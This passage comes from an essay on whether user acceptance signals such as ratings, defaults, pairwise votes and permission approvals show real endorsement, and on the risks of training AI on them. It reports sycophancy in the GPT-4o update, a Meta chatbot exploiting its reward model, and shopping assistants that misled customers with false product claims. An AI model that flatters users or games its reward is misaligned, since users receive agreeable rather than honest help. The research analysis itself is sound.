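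Han and colleagues present the lower weight as a reasonable compromise. It caused no obvious repetition and reduced the helpfulness score by about 4%. They also say that hearts are a practical but indirect measure of satisfaction, and that developers should use the reward model together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

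Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions.

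OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI believes that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effect worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about them than Meta's comparison of three weights.

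The episode shows why favourable user tests offered little protection against sycophancy. Those tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on that measure. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the model differently. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a launch over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

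### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on reactions

In March 2026, another team at Meta was more sceptical about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would respond to a reply by continuing the conversation, leaving a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or writing a comment. It concluded, for four reasons, that the scores from these predictive models should not serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

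- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the full answer that follows, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models favoured flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, such as making images. A model could predict ratings from the activity without judging the reply.
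- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the prediction too much, at the expense of the latest reply.

The first two biases would explain why the assistant trained on hearts asked fewer questions and said goodbye so often. The last two mean that a score can depend on things the reply didn't cause.

The team had also seen engagement fall after training optimized too heavily for an imperfect reward. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on conversations with the public scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually good result. A similar model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When users tried the new version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit weaknesses in the first reward model, and now treats a reward-model preference rate above 65% as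 a warning.

*CharacterFlywheel* still uses two of the signals, continuing the conversation and leaving a thumbs-up, but in a more limited way. The chatbot writes several replies to a real message, reward models rank them, and the best reply becomes a training example if it scores well enough. The main score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies, and the user signals add to it. This makes the chatbot less likely to find strange replies that happen to score well. But the biases can still affect which replies it learns from, and Meta judges each new version by how much people use it, which is another kind of acceptance.

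### How training widens the gap

Training on acceptance reinforces whatever led people to accept an answer, whether or not they endorsed it. People may give a thumbs-up because an answer is useful, because it agrees with them, or because the conversation is ending. The recorded reaction is the same in each case, so the reward model can't distinguish between these reasons. Depending on which reasons people had, training will produce more useful answers, more agreement, or more conversation endings.

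According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that exploit their rewards, sycophancy arises when the reward model learns that people prefer answers that mirror their views and the language model learns to exploit that association. The survey also says that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes, not because they know less. Making models more capable may therefore make them more sycophantic.

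The next table uses invented figures to show how the gap grows. Users would endorse 600 of a model's 1,000 answers if they fully understood them. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of those 600 and 30% of the other 400. The developer could then train the model to be more accurate or more flattering.

| | Original model | More accurate model | More flattering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers users would endorse | 600 | 700 | 550 |
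| Thumbs-up for those answers | 540 (90%) | 630 (90%) | 528 (96%) |
| Thumbs-up for other answers | 120 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 315 (70%) |
| Total thumbs-up | 660 | 720 | 843 |
| Likelihood ratio of a thumbs-up | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |

If thumbs-ups are the only reward, training will favour the flattering model, which gets the most thumbs-ups but gives the fewest answers that users would endorse. A thumbs-up also becomes weaker evidence that users would endorse an answer, as its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.4. So even if a developer checked the ratings against users' considered opinions before training and found that they agreed fairly well, it could be wrong to rely on the ratings after training.

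In the earlier examples of contracts and subscriptions, a company that misreads its customers' acceptance of a clause doesn't usually change their reasons for accepting it. Training, however, searches a huge number of possible answers for those that people accept, so it tends to find any that they accept for bad reasons.

The same could happen with permission prompts. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever users approved its requests, the agent could get more reward by doing what users want or by making its requests look routine. If users refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in their sessions, the reward would do little to discourage the agent from requesting them.

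But the gap doesn't have to grow. Training on approval will make a model more useful if useful answers are the easiest way to earn approval. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. Other rewards can also limit a bad influence, as OpenAI's main reward signal did before the update.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to undermine a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. Selecting for high scores did not much change how common harmful answers were. A broader reward therefore seems to have avoided most of the bias in users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct the harmful behaviour.

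Developers' published practice in 2026 varies with the signal and the product. Meta's character team uses reactions to help rank replies but not as a direct reward. Cursor trains its coding agent on what users do with its work. An edit that stays in a user's code is probably better evidence than a heart reaction, because the programmer has had time to run the code, though some edits stay because nobody has looked at them again. In August, Anthropic treated the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users were approving commands by reflex.

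## What do choices between AI answers reveal, compared with what people say?

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers rather than from thumbs-ups. Choosing is often easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be confident that it beats another. Comparisons also help with users who would give every answer a thumbs-up, because they have to favour one.

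### Scores without a zero

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume that the probability of picking A depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the scores are *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Lambert notes that adding the same number to every score does not change these probabilities.

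Suppose 100 people ask an assistant when the last train leaves, and each sees the same two answers, A and B. Both give the wrong time, but A is friendlier, and 73 people pick it. A reward model could fit these choices equally well with scores of 1 and 0, −4 and −5, or 101 and 100 for A and B. The same scores would fit if both answers were right and 73 people still picked A. The choices show that people prefer A to B, but not whether they want either answer.

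The added number can also differ between prompts, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A useless answer to one prompt may score higher than an excellent answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises developers not to treat a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Public rankings of AI models have the same gap. LMArena (2025), which runs the ranking long known as Chatbot Arena, explains that only the differences between its scores are meaningful. To keep the scale steady over time, it fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral, at 1,114 and scored the others relative to it. Users prefer a model with 1,300 points to Mixtral, but they may still be unhappy with both.

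### What a "neither" button adds

A developer can supply the missing zero by letting people reject both answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as a third option and set its score to zero. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the answers' scores on this scale, then

P(A) = exp(*R*(A)) / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))),

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

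Dividing the first by the second gives exp(*R*(A)), so A's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for "neither". The score is positive if A gets more votes than "neither" and negative if it gets fewer. The table applies this formula to invented votes on the wrong train times and on a pair of correct ones.

| | Two wrong answers | Two correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who pick A | 22 | 66 |
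| People who pick B | 8 | 24 |
| People who pick neither | 70 | 10 |
| A's share of votes for A or B | 73% | 73% |
| Score of A | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| Score of B | −2.2 | 0.9 |

Without the button, a developer would see the same 73% in both cases.

The new zero marks the standard people apply to a particular prompt. Rho and Lee expect that standard to be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. The standard also depends on what happens after someone rejects both answers. A paid rater who presses "neither" moves on to the next pair, whereas a user has to do without an answer. A rater's "neither" therefore shows that the answers fell short, but not that a user would rather have had no answer.

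The distinction matters when a system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. If all the answers are bad, the user gets the least bad one. In an experiment with film reviews, Rho and Lee found that unacceptable answers got through more than twice as often when the system chose from 32 candidates as when it wrote only one. Their alternative writes answers in small batches, stops when one scores clearly above zero, and can decline to answer if none does. It reduced these failures by 70%.

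The method works only if the training data keep the true share of "neither" votes. If a developer doubled the number of those votes to balance the data, every score would fall by about 0.7, and some answers that most people accept would drop below zero.

Developers who collect these votes don't always use them. According to Rho and Lee, an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, left out the pairs that raters had marked as having no valid answer. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), tells raters to use the label only for "egregious issues" and otherwise to pick a winner, so raters may pick an answer they think is mediocre. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, records "both unacceptable" separately but counts it as a tie in its ratings, so two agents that both fail get the same result as two that do equally well.

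### How often people reject both answers

Chatbot Arena has had a "both are bad" button since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes cast up to August 2024 and found that 17% were for "both are bad". If the site had required a winner, about one vote in six would have recorded a preference for an answer the voter had rejected. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a lower share in a recent, much smaller test, where people comparing models at a research conference and online cast 129 of 1,291 votes (10%) for "both are bad". The two groups judged different models and asked different questions, so the lower share may not reflect better answers.

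Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of unchanged models, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Yet when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

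The rise was almost as large after the researchers allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions seem to explain little of it. It also appeared among people who voted repeatedly. Voters may have come to expect more as AI improved, or become better at spotting mistakes, but the votes don't show which. Chatbot Arena's volunteers are unusually interested in AI, so other users' standards may have risen less.

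A "neither" button measures what people accept at the time. An answer that voters accepted in 2023 might not have satisfied them a year later, even though they would have ranked it the same way against the same alternatives. Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for every pair, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They also recommend keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons to measure how far the standard has moved.

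### When all the answers are alike

A "neither" vote shows that the answers on offer lack something the user wants, but not what it is. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. In one of the paper's examples, a person tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, but their choices can't reveal this if every answer offered is secular.

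Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing them everyday prompts with four possible answers each. Three of the four answers represented different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the two. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

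Taking more answers from the same model doesn't help much. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included at least one answer with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Models also learned people's preferences much better from these varied sets than from ordinary ones, even when the ordinary answers came from 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

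The 41% figure is rough because it covers two broad dimensions of values and relies on an AI judge that classified the models' answers correctly 80% to 91% of the time. Newer models may also give more varied answers. But the improvement from 15% to 60% came from changing only the answers on offer, without asking people anything new.

Similar options can also distort the scores a developer calculates. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether one score per model could explain votes on Chatbot Arena. Judging by their results against the same rivals, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 should have beaten the smaller one in 60.3% of the votes that had a winner. It won 64.7%. The researchers found the same pattern across many related models. They suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides more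 votes. A company that compares a new model only with its predecessor may therefore overestimate how much better people will like the new one.

Near-copies can affect the zero point too. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept answer A and 40 press "neither", which gives A a score of 0.4. If the developer adds a nearly identical second answer, the 60 people may split evenly between the two. A then gets 30 votes against 40 for "neither", so its score falls to −0.3 and it looks unacceptable, although nobody has changed their mind.

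### Teaching an AI by choosing

Choices from well-designed menus can be more informative than what people write. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 American adults, using lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. The participants then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test two versions of Claude Opus 4.5, one given the participant's earlier choices and the other given the written instructions.

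Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously. They received a fixed $5 plus the outcome of one lottery that either they or one of the AIs had chosen. They earned $12 on average.

| What the AI knew about the participant | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The written instructions | 71% |
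| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, but only if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal common inconsistencies in how people treat risk. Two easy choices did worse. Nearly everyone picks the same lottery when one is clearly better, so an easy choice provides little information about the individual.

The instructions were weaker mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each participant's preferences from their 13 choices, an AI that saw only the description predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the AI that saw the 13 choices. A well-worded statement can therefore convey as much as a set of choices. Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Participants were hardly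 better than chance at guessing which would work better for them.

The test favoured choices in one respect, because the researchers measured success by predicting more choices of the same kind. If someone wrote that they wanted to avoid risk and then kept gambling, their instructions counted as wrong, even though they might regret the gambling and still think the instructions were right.

These menus were very different from a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Participants could see every prize and probability, the lotteries were not tied to anything else they needed, and turning one down only meant taking the other. Participants chose from 13 different menus, while a user who accepts a product and its terms together makes one choice from one menu. That choice may reveal as little as an easy choice between lotteries.

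### What people say they want and what they rate highly

AI answers differ in many more ways than lotteries do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then each talked to several models and rated the answers, giving 29,347 rated answers from 21 models in total.

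Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, after allowing for other differences. Answers with lists and headings also tended to get higher ratings, and refusals lower ones. The survey did not cover any of these features, and participants' priorities among the seven attributes it did cover only weakly predicted how much weight they gave to length.

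On average, people who said an attribute was important showed no detectable extra preference for answers that scored well on a simple text measure of it. But some of these measures were crude, such as the one for factual answers, which counted numbers and capitalised words. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on the attributes they themselves valued. Their stated priorities were therefore meaningful, but too general to show how long an answer should be.

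Written feedback was more specific. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favored length less in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers favored it more. The study's automatic rules caught only about a fifth of these requests, so the feedback may contain more information than the study could use.

Neither what people did nor what they said helped much in predicting which answers a particular person would prefer. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities made no detectable improvement, nor did using their other ratings to estimate how much they cared about each feature. Written feedback improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved it by 1.11. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is very little data for learning someone's taste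 when the answers differ in so many ways at once.

Participants tended to rate longer answers higher, but they also often saw them as more factual and informative, so they may have been rewarding the information rather than the length. A developer who trained a model on these ratings could end up with longer answers that contain no more information.

### Separating the AI's preferences from the user's

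The framework by Suleymanov mentioned earlier tries to separate an AI agent's preferences from those of the user it chooses for. It assumes that the agent follows the user's preferences with probability *α* and its own the rest of the time. If *u* measures how much the user values each option and *v* how much the agent does, the probability that the agent picks option *x* is

P(*x*) = *α* · *u*(*x*) / Σ *u*(*y*) + (1 − *α*) · *v*(*x*) / Σ *v*(*y*),

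where the sums run over every option *y* on the menu.

Suppose an agent often books one of three hotels, A, B or C, for a user. The user values them in the ratio 3:2:1, the agent values them in the ratio 1:2:3, and the agent follows the user's preferences half the time.

| Hotels available | What the user would pick | What the agent would pick for itself | What the agent actually picks |
|---|---|---|---|
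| A, B and C | 50%, 33%, 17% | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A and B | 60%, 40% | 33%, 67% | 47%, 53% |

When all three hotels are available, the agent seems to have no preference. When C is full, the agent starts to favour B over A. Under the model's assumptions, someone with a single fixed set of values would keep choosing A and B equally often, so the change implies that the agent has two sets of preferences.

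If an analyst can also observe what the user would choose, they can use the model to identify *α* and both sets of preferences, unless the agent's choices exactly match the user's. In that case, the analyst can't tell whether the agent shares the user's preferences or is deferring to them. If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, they can recover both sets of preferences but can't tell which belongs to the user, as described earlier. The user could resolve this by saying which set is theirs.

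These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must follow the user equally often on every menu, and the analyst must see enough repeated choices to know the probabilities. The user and the agent must also each keep the same odds between two options whatever else is available. Nearly identical options can break this last assumption, as in the example with the "neither" button. If two of the hotels were almost identical, a perfectly obedient agent might seem to have preferences of its own. The framework also has no zero point, since doubling all of a user's values changes nothing. To learn whether the user wanted a hotel at all, the analyst would need "book nothing" on the menu.

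### How much the menu matters

The studies give no strong reason to prefer choices to statements as evidence in general. In the lottery experiment, replacing written instructions with 13 choices improved predictions by three percentage points. Replacing two easy choices with two harder ones made about as much difference. In PRISM, neither choices nor statements helped much in predicting individual preferences.

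Changing the options people were offered had larger effects in other studies. Asking for varied answers quadrupled how often a set included traditional values, and adding a free alternative in the Austrian experiment cut acceptance of tracking from about 90% to 25%. This comparison is only rough, because the figures measure different things and none of the studies varied both the options and the kind of evidence across the full range.

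Survey ratings also limit people to the items listed. PRISM participants who wanted shorter answers could not say so when they rated the seven attributes, because length was not one of them. They could say so in their own words in the feedback box.

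## When does acceptance indicate endorsement, and how can a developer check?

Suppose a company adds a memory feature that lets its AI assistant save details from each chat and use them in later ones. The feature is on by default, and after a month 92% of users still have it on. The company wants to know how many users endorse it.

In this fictional example, 80 of every 1,000 users have turned memory off and the other 920 (92%) have left it on. If nobody who wants the feature has turned it off, at most 92% of users endorse it. The actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 92%, because people also leave features on when they haven't noticed them.

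### Seven conditions

The court cases and experiments described so far suggest seven conditions that make acceptance good evidence of endorsement, though the list is not an established standard. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who interprets a behavioural or survey score as alignment with users should define what the score measures and give evidence for that interpretation.

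| Condition | Practical test | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The user noticed what they accepted | Ask a random sample which features they have on | Students agreed to hand over their first-born children |
| The user understood it | Describe a situation and ask what the product would do | A programmer lets an agent run a file without knowing what it contains |
| The user could refuse at a tolerable cost | Go through the steps of refusing and list what the user loses | Readers of a German news site had to pay to avoid tracking |
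| The user could refuse it separately | Check whether the user can refuse it and keep everything else | Gemini users had to allow training to keep their chat history |
| The presentation was neutral | Reverse the default for a random group and compare | A shop ticked the cookie boxes in advance |
| The consequences were the user's own | Find out who bears the cost of a bad decision | Paid testers approved a dangerous command on a test system |
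| The user would accept again after experience | Ask again once the user has seen the results | Claude users sent a message it had drafted and regretted it |

Noticing matters because a user who has never heard of memory will leave it on whether or not they would like it. The company could show a sample of users a list of features, including some that don't exist, and ask which ones they have on. Suppose the answers imply that 420 of the 920 know about memory. The company should then stop counting the other 500 as supporters. Endorsement could still be anywhere from 0% to 92%, because those 500 might like memory if they knew about it.

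Users can also notice a feature but misunderstand it. For example, they might think the assistant remembers only what they ask it to. To check, the company could ask them whether the assistant might consider an illness they mentioned in March when they request holiday ideas in June. Suppose 300 of the 420 answer correctly. If those 300 could also refuse easily, their decision to leave memory on would suggest that at least 30% of users endorse it.

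Even people who know what they are accepting may agree because refusing is too burdensome. Jeff Sovern noted on a consumer law blog that nine students in the NameDrop experiment raised concerns about the clause claiming their first-born children, and all nine joined anyway. People will put up with the burden of refusing if it is small compared with how much they mind what they are refusing. Having to spend five minutes in a settings menu to turn off an AI's memory won't deter someone who fears that a colleague will see their medical history, but it may deter someone who finds memory mildly annoying.

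Users can lose something they want by refusing, even when refusing is quick and free. Suppose turning memory off also stops people from searching their old chats. The company gives a random group of the 300 informed users separate switches for memory and search, and the results imply that 60 of the 300 would turn memory off if they could keep the search. The minimum then falls to 24% and the maximum to 86%.

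Presentation matters partly because users treat it as advice. Beshears and colleagues note that some people accept a default because they believe it is a careful recommendation from whoever set it. That trust may be reasonable. But if users leave memory on because they trust the company's judgment, the company can't cite their acceptance as independent support for that judgment.

People may also choose differently when they will have to live with the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took fewer risks with gambles that would really pay out than with imaginary ones. A manager who turns memory on for 500 employees may be choosing carefully, but the employees will be the ones finding old details in new documents. The manager's choice is therefore weak evidence of what the employees want.

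Finally, a first choice is partly a prediction. Until users have used memory for a while, they can't know whether it will save them time or bring up a divorce at the wrong moment.

### Checking what people expect

A company can't make every user study every term. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) propose that companies instead find out what customers already expect and warn them only about terms that are worse than they expect. They call the research into customers' expectations "term substantiation".

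Under the proposal, companies with more than 500 employees or over $20 million in annual retail sales would regularly survey a representative sample of their customers about how terms apply in specific situations, such as whether a home insurance policy would pay for flood damage. If significantly more than half of customers believed that a term was better for them than it was, the company would have to warn about it.

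The warning would appear in a box with a standard border, starting with the terms customers considered most important. Customers would have to agree to these terms separately, and the company would have to show that most people who read the box understood it. Competitors and consumer groups could submit their own surveys. If a company failed to give a proper warning, courts would refuse to enforce the surprising term, partly by applying section 211 of the Restatement.

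The box would not include terms that were at least as good as customers expected, and courts would enforce those terms even if they appeared only in small print. The company could also leave out a surprising term if most customers who understood it said they would have preferred no warning.

Ayres and Schwartz illustrate the idea with a 1989 survey of 1,484 adults about home insurance. In the survey, 54% wrongly thought that a standard policy excluded riot damage, and most of those with an opinion wrongly thought that it covered floods. An insurer would have to warn customers about floods but not about riots.

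The earlier inequality, *c* ≤ *g* − *o*, shows why the mistake about floods matters more. People who haven't read a term apply the limit, *g* − *o*, to the cost they imagine. Suppose the limit is $25 a month. Someone who imagines that a term will cost them $20 would still accept it after learning that the real cost is $10, but someone who imagines $10 would not accept it after learning that the real cost is $30. So acceptance is still good evidence that the real cost is within the limit, as long as people expect the term to be at least as bad as it is. A survey can establish whether they expect this, even if nobody has read the contract.

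In a demonstration survey, Ayres and Schwartz asked 242 people at Yale and a nearby grocery store about Facebook's terms. Most used Facebook, and 77% said they had never read the terms. A majority were too optimistic on only four of the 25 questions. On one of the other questions, 54% knew that Facebook could use their name and photo in an ad for a restaurant whose page they had "liked".

The sample was too small and unusual to show what Facebook users in general believed, and the researchers did not test whether a warning box would improve understanding. Their main results come from people who had to pick an answer. Others could choose "I have no idea", and the researchers estimate that 41% of those who did would have guessed correctly. Forcing a guess may help a regulator find common mistakes. But a developer who wants to know whether users understood what they accepted should let them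 say they don't know, because people who don't understand can still guess correctly.

The majority rule can also hide mistakes that matter to a developer. In the memory example, 240 informed users would still keep the feature if they had separate switches. Suppose 80 of them wrongly believe that deleting a chat also deletes the memories taken from it. Because they are a minority, the company wouldn't have to warn anyone, but it could rely on only 160 acceptances, which lowers the minimum level of endorsement to 16%.

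Term substantiation also fails to detect discontent when people have learned to expect bad terms. If every assistant keeps chats forever and everyone knows it, the term needs no warning, even if every user dislikes it. Ayres and Schwartz point out that a warning may change what people expect, so that the company can later put the same term in the fine print. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent surprises, but people who know about a term may still dislike it or be unable to avoid it by choosing another product.

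The survey's wording also affects the result. Ayres and Schwartz compare asking whether a website may "use" uploaded photographs with asking whether it may sell them for funeral home advertisements. A company that prefers not to issue warnings would choose the first question, which is one reason to let competitors run their own surveys.

### Better measurements and what they cost

The company can learn more by changing the choice it offers users. The table gives fictional results from five more tests on random samples of all its users. Each user first reads a two-sentence explanation of memory, including what happens when they delete a chat.

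| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Users must choose "Memory on" or "Memory off", with equal buttons and neither selected | 46% choose on | 46% prefer memory to no memory |
| Users can also choose "Remember only what I ask you to" | 22% choose full memory, 41% limited memory and 37% none | Fewer than half of the 46% want full memory most |
| Users who go without memory get $1 a month off | 26% choose on | About 20% of users want memory but would give it up for $1 a month |
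| Users try memory for two months, then choose again | 80% of those who first chose on do so again, as do 25% of those who first chose off | 50% prefer memory after using it |
| For three months, an "Off" button appears under every answer that uses memory | 60% turn memory off, and a fifth of them turn it back on | 52% still have memory on |

The required choice narrows the estimate most, replacing a range of 16% to 86% with a single figure of 46%, half of the original 92%. Its main drawback is that it interrupts people. Some will press either button to get back to work, and others will put the decision off. Beshears and colleagues report that when one employer gave new staff 30 days to decide whether to join its pension plan, about 95% made a decision, but some needed repeated reminders.

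Removing a default doesn't always change what people choose. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. When the researchers required some of them to choose a search engine and guided them through the change, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing. Most had evidently stayed with Google because they thought it was better, not because they hadn't bothered to change a setting.

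But many of them had little experience of Bing. The researchers paid a second group $10 to use it for two weeks. Of the Google users who took the offer, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. A required choice alone would not have shown this. But paid trials are slow and expensive, and they include only people willing to take the money. Those who turned it down probably liked Bing less, so the 33% is likely too high for Google users in general. The memory example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone agrees to the trial.

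It also matters that the researchers asked people to choose again. They paid a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and did not ask them to choose again afterward. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of the people who kept it, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

A company could combine a trial with a required choice by turning memory on for a month and then asking users whether to keep it. Simulations by Allcott and colleagues suggest that asking is essential. If every browser started with Bing and later required users to choose a search engine, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would be about as well off as before. If browsers simply made Bing the default, users would lose the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would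 fail to switch back. The participants were paid survey takers, and people may think harder about a feature that stores their chats than about a search engine, so the figures could be quite different for memory.

Varying the price shows how strong users' preferences are. In the same experiment, paying Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, but paying $25 raised it only to 74%. Before the payments, someone who would switch for $1 and someone who would turn down $25 both counted as Google users. In the memory example, the discount similarly separates people who find the feature handy from those who would miss it. However, the company has to pay for this information, and users' choices still depend partly on their incomes.

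Without the third option, the company might have kept full memory as the only version because of the 46%, but the limited version is more popular than either alternative. However, the limited version takes work to build, and every extra option makes it harder for users to decide. Beshears and colleagues cite a study of pension plans in which every ten additional funds were associated with participation 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. Separate switches have the same drawback, so a company might test many of them on small samples and give everyone only those that people use.

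A developer can make memory easy to turn off and count how many users turn it back on, which requires no survey or payment. Users who return to it because they miss it have tried both versions. The count will understate how many want memory, because some people forget to turn it back on. The company also has to accept that more people will turn memory off if doing so is easy.

Later ratings can help a developer check individual answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from customers simulated by another AI model. Each customer asked about three products and could buy one or none. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

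Training the assistant on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation increased their satisfaction but lowered the average score below zero, which means that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to mislead them, for example by claiming that products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings that customers gave after learning whether the purchase met their needs raised both satisfaction and the score. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained on later ratings also did better. Developers can simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it, but the simulation may not predict what a real customer would regret.

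### Using weak signals in training

Developers who have only records of acceptance can still train on them, as long as they don't treat each one as an endorsement. A user who leaves memory on has shown, at most, that they dislike it less than the trouble of turning it off. A system that personalises the assistant could use this as an upper limit on the user's dislike, but it should not infer that the user would like the assistant to remember more, such as their location.

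The system could also model which options the user considered. Let *n* be the probability that a user considers turning memory off, and let *k* be the probability that someone who considers it leaves it on. Users who never consider it always leave it on, so

P(on) = (1 − *n*) + *n* · *k*.

Suppose *k* is 95% for users who want memory and 10% for those who don't, as with the free switch in the earlier example. If everyone considers the choice, the likelihood ratio of leaving memory on is 9.5. If only 16% of users in each group consider it, the probabilities of leaving it on are 99.2% and 85.6%, and the ratio falls to 1.16. If half of all users want memory, about 92% of users would then leave it on, as the company observed. A reward model built on the assumption that everyone had considered the choice would use a ratio about eight times too high.

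The company could estimate *n* roughly from how many people open the settings page. Users' behaviour will also reveal some errors in the list of options. Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person does something the system had treated as impossible, the system must have had the wrong options for that person and should fall back on safe behaviour. If users type "forget what I said about my job" and the developer's model includes only on and off, the developer knows an option is missing.

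Developers can also give acceptance a low weight in training. This limits the harm but doesn't remove the bias, since even the lower of Meta's two weights for heart reactions nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye".

It may be safer to use weak signals only to find problems that people or better tests can then examine. Complaints in chats seem well suited to this. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve models with users' follow-up comments, which helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested complaints more directly by planting errors in good answers and asking models to improve the answers. A small model fixed 43% of the errors on its own and 78% after a simulated complaint, while a larger model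 fixed 86% and 96%. Real complaints helped too, although the automatic scoring was less reliable on those.

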